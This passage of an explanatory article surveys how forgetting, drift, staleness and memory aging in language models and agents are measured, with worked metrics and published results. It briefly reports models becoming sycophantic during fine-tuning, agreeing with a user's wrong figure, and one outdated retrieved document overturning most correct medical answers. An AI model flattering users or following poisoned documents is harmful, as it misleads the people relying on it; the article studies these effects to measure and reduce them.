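# How forgetting, drift and stability over time are measured in large AI systems

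## What changes when an AI system forgets, drifts or ages?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which token, a word or part of a word, comes next. It writes a reply by choosing one token after another. Companies use these models to build assistants, and also agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Many of these systems stay in service for months, while their makers retrain the model, stored notes accumulate, and facts about the world change. A system that states a fact correctly in January can get it wrong in June. Researchers describe such changes as forgetting, drift, staleness or aging, but these terms refer to different events, often in different parts of the system.

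### Where the information sits

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory in brains and machines, that a language model's information is stored in its weights, its context window and external memory.

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns input into output. During training, an algorithm runs text through the network, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Whatever the model can produce about French history or Python grammar comes from the weights, but it is spread across many of them rather than stored as an entry someone could look up. The weights stop changing when training ends, so the model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

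Further training alters the weights, mostly in one of two ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods adjust the same weights that hold everything the model learned before.

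Each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. The last step, the output head, turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. Users see only the output, so the hidden states can change a good deal without users noticing.

The context window is the text that the model can take in at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents, and it changes with every message. Windows now reach millions of tokens, but Liang and colleagues note that models make less use of the middle of a long window than of its two ends, so as a conversation grows, the model can miss a fact that is still in the window. When a session (one conversation or work period) ends, the software normally clears the window, and the model starts the next session with no memory of the last. In long sessions the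 software may also compact the window by replacing older text with a summary. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), a record of months of software development with an agent, reports that these summaries kept the plan but lost the reasons behind it. In the same project, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed in three sessions in a row, even though the design documents were in the window each time.

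External memory is text or data stored outside the network, such as a file of notes about a user. It reaches the model through retrieval, in which a search selects stored passages that seem relevant and copies them into the context window. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a life cycle in which software writes the notes, merges duplicates, settles conflicts, retrieves what it needs and discards the rest. Any of these steps can change the assistant's later answers without changing the model's weights.

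Not everything in these three places counts as memory in the strict sense. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines memory as a persistent state that the system writes during training or use and can later read, and that systematically affects its output. The text in a context window does not automatically qualify as long-term memory. A bigger window adds working space but no storage between sessions, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). The division into three places also has exceptions. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer designs, such as Titans, that update some of their parameters during use, so a conversation can alter the network itself.

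### One wrong figure, five causes

Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that the household's grocery budget is $400 a month. The assistant gives the right figure when asked a week later, but a wrong one in June.

The assistant may have forgotten the figure. Suppose the company fine-tuned a private copy of the model on the user's records, which stored the figure in the weights, and in spring fine-tuned the same copy on travel bookings. The second round overwrote part of the first, and the assistant now answers $350. Forgetting here means losing an ability or fact that the system demonstrably had earlier. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this loss from a justified change of belief. If the user raises the budget to $450 and the assistant then answers $450, it has forgotten nothing. The paper also distinguishes forgetting from cases where new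 training improves performance on old material. The effect of later training on earlier tasks, good or bad, is usually called backward transfer, and averaging it over many tasks can hide losses behind gains.

Representational drift is a change in the hidden states that the same input produces at two points in time. It can happen without making the model's answers wrong, but it can cause errors when another component still reads the hidden states in the old way. If the company had trained a small budget-alert program on January's hidden states and kept it after updating the model, the assistant might still write $400 while the alert fires at $300. The term comes from neuroscience, where the neurons that carry a representation change over days and weeks while the animal behaves as before. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reports a counterpart in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model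 that writes programs. For 16 pieces of Python grammar, the model's errors on the tokens that the grammar dictates levelled off within the first 4% of training. But for the 169 pieces of grammar whose neurons were measured, the set of neurons that responded most to each piece was still changing at the end of training.

Behavioral drift is a change in what the system does on comparable inputs, such as a change in its style, opinions or goals. The assistant's notes may still list the budget as $400, and retrieval may still find them, but the assistant has become more agreeable since the last update. When the user writes that the budget is surely $500, it agrees. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tracked 15 aspects of behavior, including this tendency, known as sycophancy, while training four models on mathematics and programming. During fine-tuning,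 some aspects, including sycophancy, got worse early and then partly recovered, while the hidden states kept moving away from those of the starting model. A return to normal behavior is therefore weak evidence that the model has returned to its earlier internal state.

An AI system's answers can go stale even if the system doesn't change. In April the user raised the budget to $550 in a banking app but never told the assistant, so it still answers $400. Weights go stale in the same way, because they are learned from training data, which *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes as a snapshot of a world that keeps evolving. Even when the weights are up to date, an outdated document can lead the model to a wrong answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right unaided. Stale answers differ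 from invented ones because they were once true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses each model's training cutoff to help tell the two apart.

Memory aging is a decline in recall as a system is used, whatever the cause. Perhaps the assistant rewrites its notes every week to keep them short, and the twelfth rewrite turned "groceries $400" into "careful with food spending", from which the model produced a plausible $380. Or perhaps the notes are complete but now hold a dozen budgets, and retrieval returns the one for holidays. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measures such declines in agents whose weights never change. The term overlaps with the others, since a stale note also lowers recall.

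The repair depends on the cause, which a few checks can help identify. An engineer can ask the saved January copy of the model the question without showing it the notes. If that copy answers $400 and the June copy does not, the training in between is the likely cause. If the notes list $400 but the bank's figure is $550, the notes are out of date. If the notes no longer contain a figure, it was lost when they were rewritten. If the right figure is in the context window and the assistant abandons it only when the user suggests another, the fault is in the assistant's behavior.

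### What a measurement of change needs

All of these checks compare a system with something else on the same question. A proper comparison needs a reference point, a fixed set of probes, a score or distance, a time axis and a control.

The reference point is the earlier state with which later ones are compared. It is usually a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model or a set moment in an agent's operation. Without it, nobody can tell whether the system lost a fact or never had it. Elcock and colleagues use the four models as they were before the extra training. However, a reference can itself be unusual. One of their models, Llama 3.1-8B, started with unusual values on a few measures, and reinforcement learning produced a clear shift only on those measures.

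Probes are the questions or inputs that the tester repeats at each checkpoint. Their wording has to stay the same, or a change in the answer may only reflect a change in the question. The answer key may still have to change. From April on, for example, the correct grocery budget is $550. Probes can also go out of date, and *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) counts the aging of benchmarks as a separate source of change, alongside shifts in the input data, contaminated memory and altered tools. If a system has external memory, a test question can end up in its notes. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent read its memory during a test but not write to it.

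The choice of score decides how much of a change becomes visible. Imagine that the model gives these probabilities to the possible answers on the grocery budget, and that $400 is still correct:

| Answer | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $500 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Anything else | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Accuracy is the share of probes that the system answers correctly. If the model always gives its most probable answer, accuracy on this probe is perfect in both months. Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Here it rises from 0.11 to 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which shows a weakening that doesn't change accuracy.

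KL divergence measures how far one whole probability distribution departs from another. With P for the old distribution and Q for the new,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. For the table it comes to about 0.40. With the months swapped it comes to about 0.62, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state the direction. KL divergence requires no answer key, which makes it easy to apply to open-ended text, but it also cannot tell damage from improvement. Had the user raised the budget to $500, the same 0.40 would be a step toward the truth. Sanati and colleagues make the general point that accuracy throws information away: behavior can change while the score stays put.

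A common measure of change in hidden states is cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies it to items that were not part of the new training. The average distance reached about 11% under ordinary fine-tuning and settled near 5% under self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its own earlier predictions.

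Researchers can measure time in training steps, tokens, sessions or calendar days, and these units do not convert into one another. If nobody retrains a model, its training token count stays the same while its facts get older each day. Uneven spacing between checkpoints also causes errors. Wilam's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart early in training and up to 91,000 steps apart later, and a model can change more over a longer gap even if its rate of change is slowing. Wilam therefore compares only pairs of checkpoints that are similar distances apart.

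A control is a system, or a run, that did not undergo the change. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) shows why one is needed. The researchers gave models outdated notes, for instance about a user's usual airline or the room for a meeting, and ran the same tasks without notes as a control. In tasks that only a note could settle, their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed the outdated note every time. Its accuracy was only 0.37 lower than without notes, because without them it had to guess. In other tasks, the prompt also contained the correct value. When the researchers made the outdated note look newer than that value, the model again followed the note every time, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to zero, almost three times the drop in the first set of tasks.

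Another control is to repeat a measurement when nothing has changed. Wilam drew two versions of the same test battery and ran both on one checkpoint. The two versions picked out sets of neurons that differed by 16%. Stability can therefore only mean that any change is no larger than this noise.

### The word "aging"

Aging is a metaphor, and authors measure it in different ways. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, which they present as the first analysis of AI aging, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) define a model's age as the time since it was last trained on up-to-date data. They divide its prediction error at that age by its error just after training, so a value of 2 means that the error has doubled. They tested four standard kinds of model, none of them a language model, on 32 datasets from weather, hospitals, airlines and finance. Quality degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations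 of model and dataset. They stress that shifts in the data do not fully explain the decline, since one kind of model could fail on a dataset where another stayed accurate. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), however, uses "AI aging" for a decline caused by such shifts. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term the same way in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, which deals with predicting suicide risk from health records. The causes they name include changing patient populations, new diagnostic codes and the COVID-19 pandemic.

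For language models, "aging" is even less tied to elapsed time. Zhu and colleagues apply the word to four kinds of loss in an agent's memory, and Yaman Kayadibi (2025), in *Redundancy-as-Masking*, computes an "Artificial Age Score" from failures of recall, regardless of how many days have passed. Under Vela and colleagues' definition, an assistant that has just been retrained on current data has an age of zero, even if its notes have been rewritten over two hundred sessions.

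The comparison with biology can also mislead about causes. Han and colleagues warn that compressing and deleting notes are policy choices, not direct counterparts of what happens in a brain. An engineer can change the policy or restore last month's notes from a backup.

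## How much has a model forgotten after further training?

Researchers have measured forgetting in the weights for longer than any of the other changes. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a neural network that learns one thing after another can lose what it learned first, an effect now known as catastrophic forgetting. The standard scores come from continual learning, the study of models that train on a sequence of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, observed that most studies in the field reported only a model's average performance over all tasks. They proposed additional scores for how training on one task changes performance on the others.

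### The accuracy matrix

The tester prepares a test for every task in the sequence. After each round of training the model takes all the tests, and the results fill one row of a table, the accuracy matrix. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is the matrix for an imaginary model that trains on three tasks, all with four-option questions, so that an untrained network scores 25%:

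| Tested after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| Task 2 | 92 | 85 | 35 |
| Task 3 | 70 | 75 | 88 |

With T tasks, the average performance is the mean of the bottom row:

ACC = (1/T) Σ R(T, j) = (70 + 75 + 88) / 3 = 77.7.

Backward transfer compares the bottom row with the diagonal, which holds each task's score just after the model learned it:

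BWT = 1/(T − 1) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over all tasks except the last.

The score on task 1 fell from 90 to 70 and the score on task 2 fell from 85 to 75, so backward transfer is (−20 − 10)/2 = −15. The average excludes task 3 because no training came after it.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on tasks the model has yet to learn. It uses the entries just above the diagonal:

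FWT = 1/(T − 1) Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], summed over all tasks except the first,

where b(j) is the untrained network's accuracy. The model scored 40 on task 2 and 35 on task 3 before training on them, so forward transfer is (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measures forgetting on each task as the best score the model reached at any earlier stage minus its final score, then averages this across tasks. If task 1 peaked at 92 and ended at 70, a loss of 22, and task 2 lost 10, the mean forgetting is 16.

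This is one point more than the 15 that backward transfer shows. Training on task 2 raised the score on task 1 from 90 to 92, and training on task 3 then lowered it to 70. Backward transfer measures the loss from 90 instead of 92, so it misses two points on task 1, or one point when averaged over the two tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example with a larger gap, in which accuracy on a task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5. The loss from the peak is 0.3, but backward transfer gives 0.2 because it compares only the first and last scores.

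Measuring forgetting from a model's peak score tends to overstate it, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 80% and the tester draws 100 new questions at each checkpoint. The best of five scores will be almost 5 points too high on average, so the model will seem to have forgotten something. This error grows with the number of checkpoints.

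None of these scores is enough alone, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments show. They trained small networks on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, three approaches had almost the same average accuracy:

| Approach | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which holds back changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks | 0.55 | −0.19 |
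| A separate small network for each task | 0.56 | 0.00 |

The separate networks cannot forget, since nothing overwrites them, but they also learned little. Elastic weight consolidation forgot the most because it had learned more. Adding back the accuracy it lost gives an average of about 0.73 on each task just after learning it, against 0.61 for the ordinary network. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method stores examples from old tasks and blocks weight changes that would raise the error on them. It reached a final average accuracy of 0.86, with a backward transfer of +0.05. More training on each task also increased forgetting. When the ordinary network made five passes through the data instead of one, its backward transfer went from −0.08 to −0.40.

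Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with a second score, intransigence, which measures failure to learn a new task. They train a reference model on the data from all tasks so far together, then subtract the sequential model's accuracy on the newest task from the reference model's. If the reference model scored 91 on task 3 in the example, intransigence would be 91 − 88 = 3. A method that freezes the weights causes no forgetting but has high intransigence.

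The form of the test also affects the result. Suppose a network learns the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. If the tester says which pair an image belongs to, the network only has to choose between two digits. Otherwise it has to choose among ten, which is much harder. An accuracy matrix is only meaningful if every entry uses the same form of test.

For a language model, the matrix needs one more row at the top to record what the model could do before the extra training. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, gives the model many abilities that aren't divided into tasks. Testers usually sample these abilities with public benchmarks and compare the scores from before and after the extra training.

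### Counting lost answers one by one

Gains can hide losses within a single test as well as across tasks. If a model forgets one US president's name and learns another's, its accuracy on a history test does not change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) therefore tracks each question separately.

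Take a test of 1,000 four-option questions on which accuracy falls from 80% to 74%:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 690 | 110 |
| Wrong before training | 50 | 150 |

The model lost 110 correct answers and gained 50, but the average shows only the net loss of 60. Harmon and colleagues call the share of right-to-wrong flips forgetting (11% here) and the share of wrong-to-right flips backward transfer (5%). Their backward transfer is never negative, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's is the net effect and can be positive or negative. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, also uses the term only for improvements.

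Some of the flips come from guessing. A model that guessed right in January and wrong in June has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues estimate the number of such flips from the accuracies alone. They assume that the model either knows the answer to a question or picks one of the k options at random. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times out of k, so if a is the accuracy, the share of lucky guesses is

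x = (1 − a) / (k − 1).

Before training, 20% of the answers were wrong, which implies that 6.7% were lucky and that the model knew the other 73.3%. A lucky answer becomes an apparent loss if the model gets the same question wrong after training. For the probability of that, the formula uses the overall error rate after training, here 26%:

chance losses = x(before) × [1 − a(after)] = 0.067 × 0.26 = 1.7%.

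Subtracting the 1.7% attributed to chance losses from 11% leaves 9.3% forgetting. A negative result counts as zero. The formula for chance gains always gives the same amount as the one for chance losses, so backward transfer also drops by 1.7 points, from 5% to 3.3%.

They also report a ceiling for each figure. A model cannot forget more than it knew, so the ceiling for forgetting is the estimated knowledge before training, (k·a − 1)/(k − 1), or 73.3% in the example. The model's forgetting was about an eighth of that. The ceiling for backward transfer is the same estimate made after training, 65.3%. Ceilings matter when comparing models, because a weak model can show little forgetting just because it knew little before training.

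Harmon and colleagues illustrate the correction with a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. They give the corrected figure as about 6%, but the formula gives 8%, because chance losses are 0.067 × 0.30 = 2%. The error appears in the October 2025 version and remains in the 2026 conference version.

A bigger problem is that the formula subtracts too little for guessing. Suppose training changes nothing. The model scores 80% on 1,000 questions both times. It knows the answers to the same 733 and guesses afresh on the other 267. About 67 of those guesses are right the first time, and three-quarters of these, or 50, are wrong the second time. So 5% of the questions flip from right to wrong without any forgetting. The formula subtracts only 0.067 × 0.20 = 1.3%, so the remaining 3.7% is counted as forgetting.

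The mistake is to use the 20% error rate as the probability of a wrong answer after training. That rate is an average over all questions, including the many that the model knows. If the model had to guess the answer to a question before training, it usually still has to guess afterwards, and a guess has a 75% chance of being wrong.

The same problem affects the earlier example, in which the model lost 110 answers and gained 50. Suppose the model forgot 80 answers and learned none. It would still guess 20 of the 80 right, leaving 60 losses. Another 50 losses would come from earlier lucky guesses that now fail, and 50 of the 200 earlier wrong answers would now be right by luck. The totals would again be 110 lost and 50 gained. The formula's 3.3% backward transfer could therefore be entirely luck, and the real forgetting could be 8% instead of 9.3%.

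Real models probably guess less randomly than this. A model that leans toward one option tends to give the same wrong answer twice, which produces fewer chance flips. Harmon and colleagues considered one model in the study, Intellect-2, to have hardly changed from its starting model. Its corrected forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer 1.4%. Fresh random guesses on four-option questions would have made each figure about 3% at the model's level of accuracy.

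Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times. As another check, they recounted forgetting using only questions on which two runs agreed, both before and after training. For the unchanged model above, this method would give only about 1% forgetting. Its results correlated closely with the formula's across the parts of the benchmarks, which is good evidence for the ranking of models and subjects but weaker evidence for the exact percentages. A difference of two or three points between models also needs a significance test before anyone relies on it.

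### What happens in published models

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 pairs of models, each a published model and the one its makers started from. They used 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdivisions, and the 2026 version adds six sets of mathematics problems that are not multiple-choice. The table shows overall results for some pairs, as chance-corrected percentages of all questions. Model sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, or weights.

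| Further training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 6.8, 7.6, 8.0, 6.4 | 5.1, 6.2, 4.2, 5.1 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 8.5, 8.2, 8.0, 6.7 | 10.5, 11.0, 8.9, 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
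| Reasoning training, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training, little data | s1.1 7B, 14B, 32B | 7.7, 5.3, 3.9 | 9.1, 7.2, 6.2 |
| Reasoning training, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning training, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

A base model has had only pretraining. Instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%, so most of these results count as low. The losses are easy to miss in an average. Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B lost about one answer in twelve, but its average went up because it gained more answers than it lost.

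Gains were largest in mathematics, where reasoning training raised QwQ-32B's backward transfer to 54.8% on the problems without answer options. Harmon and colleagues think much of the gain from training a base model comes from better instruction following, which makes existing knowledge easier to draw out.

Losses were often largest in two groups of questions, labelled Culture and Knowledge. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B lose 25.3% of the answers in Culture and 20.6% in Knowledge. The Culture group is narrower than its name suggests, with just two tests, one on movie recommendations and one on whether statements about sports are plausible. The sports questions have only two possible answers, which makes them especially open to lucky guesses.

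Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget less. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the table supports this only when forgetting is measured as a share of the ceiling, which is higher for larger models because they knew more at the start. Raw forgetting rises from 3B to 14B and then drops, but as a share of the ceiling it is 13% in the two smallest models, then 11% and 9%. For Qwen2.5-Instruct, the shares from smallest to largest model are 17%, 14%, 11% and 9%. The pattern does not hold for every subject. In the Knowledge group, the 3B model forgot 6.8% after instruction tuning and the 14B model forgot 23.4%.

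Some measured forgetting is a change in how models present their answers. A model trained on code may answer a question about who was president of the US and then continue with a program, so the grading software cannot find the answer. Models trained to reason about code sometimes replied with a number when the test required the letter of an option. Forgetting looked large when Harmon and colleagues tested the code and mathematics models with a plain chat prompt, but it shrank when they added worked examples to show the format. They also used a second language model to extract the answers, which reduced the outliers but did not change the overall trends. Even with these precautions, a model that no longer gives the right answer may still have the knowledge in a form that is harder to draw out, and checking for this requires other tests.

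### Why earlier studies found more forgetting

Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier studies of forgetting in language models and rate the forgetting in seven of them as high. In one, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by about 10% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from dozens of subjects. The larger models in that study forgot more, whereas Harmon and colleagues found the opposite.

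The counting method cannot explain the gap. Before the chance correction, the share of questions that go from right to wrong is always at least as large as the drop in the average score, so item-level counts should make forgetting look worse than averages do.

The training data is a better explanation. Continual-learning experiments usually train on one narrow task at a time, with nothing to refresh older material, whereas companies mix many subjects in a single round of training. When Harmon and colleagues grouped the reasoning models by data, those trained on one or two subjects showed moderate to high forgetting in most categories, while those trained on a broad mix generally showed less. OpenMath2, trained on mathematics, lost more than half of its starting model's knowledge. The amount of data also matters. Models trained only a little further forgot little, but results for those trained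 on large datasets varied too much to show a trend.

Selection probably contributes too. A company that sees a model lose general knowledge during training can change the data and try again, and the failed attempts are not published. The published models also differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one choice.

Experiments from 2026 that train on one task after another still find substantial forgetting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, trained six models on 15 language tasks in three different orders. They used LoRA, an economical form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. To score the tasks they used ROUGE, which measures how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. They also tested general knowledge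 with nine subjects from MMLU. With ordinary LoRA, the losses in points were:

| Model | Forgetting on the trained tasks, across the three orders | Forgetting on MMLU, across three subject groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2 to 16.7 | 4.5 to 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7 to 9.8 | 3.5 to 7.6 |
| Llama3-3B | 10.7 to 17.7 | 1.7 to 6.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.8 to 23.7 | 7.0 to 11.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 20.4 to 27.3 | 8.3 to 14.0 |
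| Gemma2-9B | 16.8 to 19.1 | 11.5 to 13.9 |

Changing only the order of the tasks raised Qwen3-4B's forgetting from 9.2 to 16.7 points, so an experiment with a single order can give a misleading figure. Model size had no consistent effect, since the larger Qwen3 model forgot less than the smaller one but the larger Llama3 model forgot more.

The MMLU losses appear to be drops in average accuracy, because adding forgetting to final accuracy gives nearly the same starting score for each training method. The share of questions that went from right to wrong must be at least as large as the drop, and is probably larger. Gemma2-9B lost more than 11 points in every subject group, whereas instruction tuning often raised the average in Harmon and colleagues' study.

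Better training methods can prevent much of this forgetting. Wang and colleagues' method uses text generated by the original model as a stand-in for its unknown pretraining data. It then removes the part of each weight update that would increase the error on that text. On Llama3-8B, this cut forgetting in one task order from 22.0 to 6.5 points, and on Gemma2-9B it cut the performance loss in science and mathematics subjects from 11.5 to 0.9.

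Researchers disagree on whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between published reasoning models trained with the two methods. *Retaining by Doing*, which compares the methods directly on Llama and Qwen models, reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting while doing at least as well on the new task. The direct comparison is stronger evidence about the methods themselves, because published models also differ in data and starting point, and those differences may be large enough to hide the effect.

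Knowledge benchmarks can also miss part of the loss. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of models with up to 80 billion parameters, found pronounced changes in robustness and default behavior as well as stored knowledge. Instruction fine-tuning caused the largest relative change. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the answers people prefer, caused less change and sometimes partly restored a lost ability.

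Harmon and colleagues also tried to undo forgetting by merging, which averages a trained model's weights with those of its starting model. It did not reliably help, and one merged model often repeated words or numbers without ever answering. They suspect that merging fails when training has changed the weights too much. Relative to the original weights, the change was 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, where merging failed, and 1.8% for OpenThinker 7B, where merging helped slightly. However, OpenThinker had forgotten more, losing 12.6% of its answers compared with 7.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

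## Can forgetting be measured without retesting every old task?

An accuracy matrix requires a test for every old task, and nobody has a list of everything a language model learned in pretraining. Some measures avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs before and after further training.

### Loss on general text

The simplest of these measures is the rise in loss. A language model's loss on a text is its average negative log-likelihood per token, which can be computed from the text alone, without a separate set of answers. The tester sets aside some general text, computes the model's loss on it before and after the new training, and subtracts the first value from the second.

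*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) applies this to small models pretrained on web text. For almost every training algorithm in the study, the loss on web text rose most after fine-tuning on code or mathematics, and least after fine-tuning on music. Longer training also increases forgetting, so the study compares models when they reach the same loss on the new data. A model's loss before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how much it will forget. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), an alternative pretraining method produced models whose loss was similar to the usual level or slightly worse, but they forgot less for the same amount of new learning.

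A rise of 0.1 nats in loss means little to most readers, so *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) converts the loss into an amount of pretraining. A score of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts general text only as well as a model pretrained on 10% fewer tokens.

Averages can hide losses here too. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained models further on legal or German text and tracked 14 sources of general text separately. Their score is

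F = Σ w(s) max[0, loss after(s) − loss before(s)],

where w(s) is the share of source s in the general text. Any improvement counts as zero, so better predictions of code cannot cancel worse predictions of French. Individual texts differ as well. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the loss on 50,000 training examples before and after a 7-billion-parameter model trained on chemistry. The loss rose more on examples that the base model had found hard to predict.

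A rise in loss does not translate directly into lost abilities. Thede and colleagues also measured the drop in benchmark accuracy, averaged over four groups of abilities. These are three of their results for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model:

| Training on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Drop in benchmark accuracy, points | Loss on legal text (1.492 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
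| Legal text only | 0.553 | 12.2 | 0.972 |
| Legal text with 10% general text mixed in | 0.125 | 6.7 | 0.967 |
| Weights averaged: 60% original model, 40% legal-only model | 0.135 | 0.5 | 1.100 |

The last two models have almost the same rise in loss, but one lost 13 times as much accuracy as the other. The averaged model had also learned less about legal text, so it was not better in every respect. Each result comes from a single run, but all five combinations of model and subject include a similar case, where an averaged model had the larger rise in loss and the smaller drop in accuracy.

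One likely reason is that loss averages over every token, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. As in the grocery example, a model can become less certain without changing its answer. Its average loss can also stay low while it gets worse at the few tokens that determine the result of a calculation.

The choice of text matters too. The pretraining data of the Qwen3.5 models is not public, so Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as a substitute. Their training method repeats the general text on which the loss has risen most. On German, it gave Qwen3.5-9B a smaller rise in loss than a fixed 17% share of general text (0.028 against 0.035), but a larger drop in accuracy (6.1 points against 5.2). The method did worst on reasoning and mathematics. A method that uses the loss to choose its training data also has an advantage when it is scored by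 the same kind of loss.

Another substitute is text the model writes itself. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text marker, and it produced the start of a clinical trial report, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on a language for designing computer chips while penalizing changes in its predictions on such samples. This almost eliminated the drop in scores on three knowledge and science benchmarks, which suggests the samples covered much of what those benchmarks test.

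On text sampled from the old model, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence from the old model to the new one. If the old model gives a text probability P and the new model gives it probability Q, the loss on that text goes from −ln P to −ln Q, and the average of ln P − ln Q over texts sampled from the old model is KL(P‖Q). Like any KL divergence, this measure also counts changes that correct the old model's mistakes.

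### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that testers can estimate forgetting without old material or even an imitation of it. They average KL(π₀‖π) over prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one, and report that this average predicts how much the model forgets on everything else.

The idea came from a comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, dozens of times with different settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had lowered them substantially.

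Looking for the cause required far more runs than is practical with language models, so the researchers used a small three-layer network instead. They first trained it on two tasks together, with 500 images for each. One task was to name the item in a picture of clothing. In the other, the network saw a handwritten digit and could name any digit that was also even or also odd, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a 4. The researchers then trained the network further on digits alone and used its accuracy on clothing to measure forgetting.

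Forgetting followed the same curve against KL divergence for every training method, across about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints per method. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the hidden activations explained 52% to 55%.

A correlation like this could arise if harsher training simply increased both quantities. To test the claim more directly, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which training labels would stay as close as possible to the starting network's answers while always being correct. This means removing the wrong digits from the network's answers and scaling up the rest. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives 0.6 to the digit 4, 0.3 to the other even digits together and 0.1 to the odd ones. The ideal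 labels are then 4 in two-thirds of cases and another even digit in one-third.

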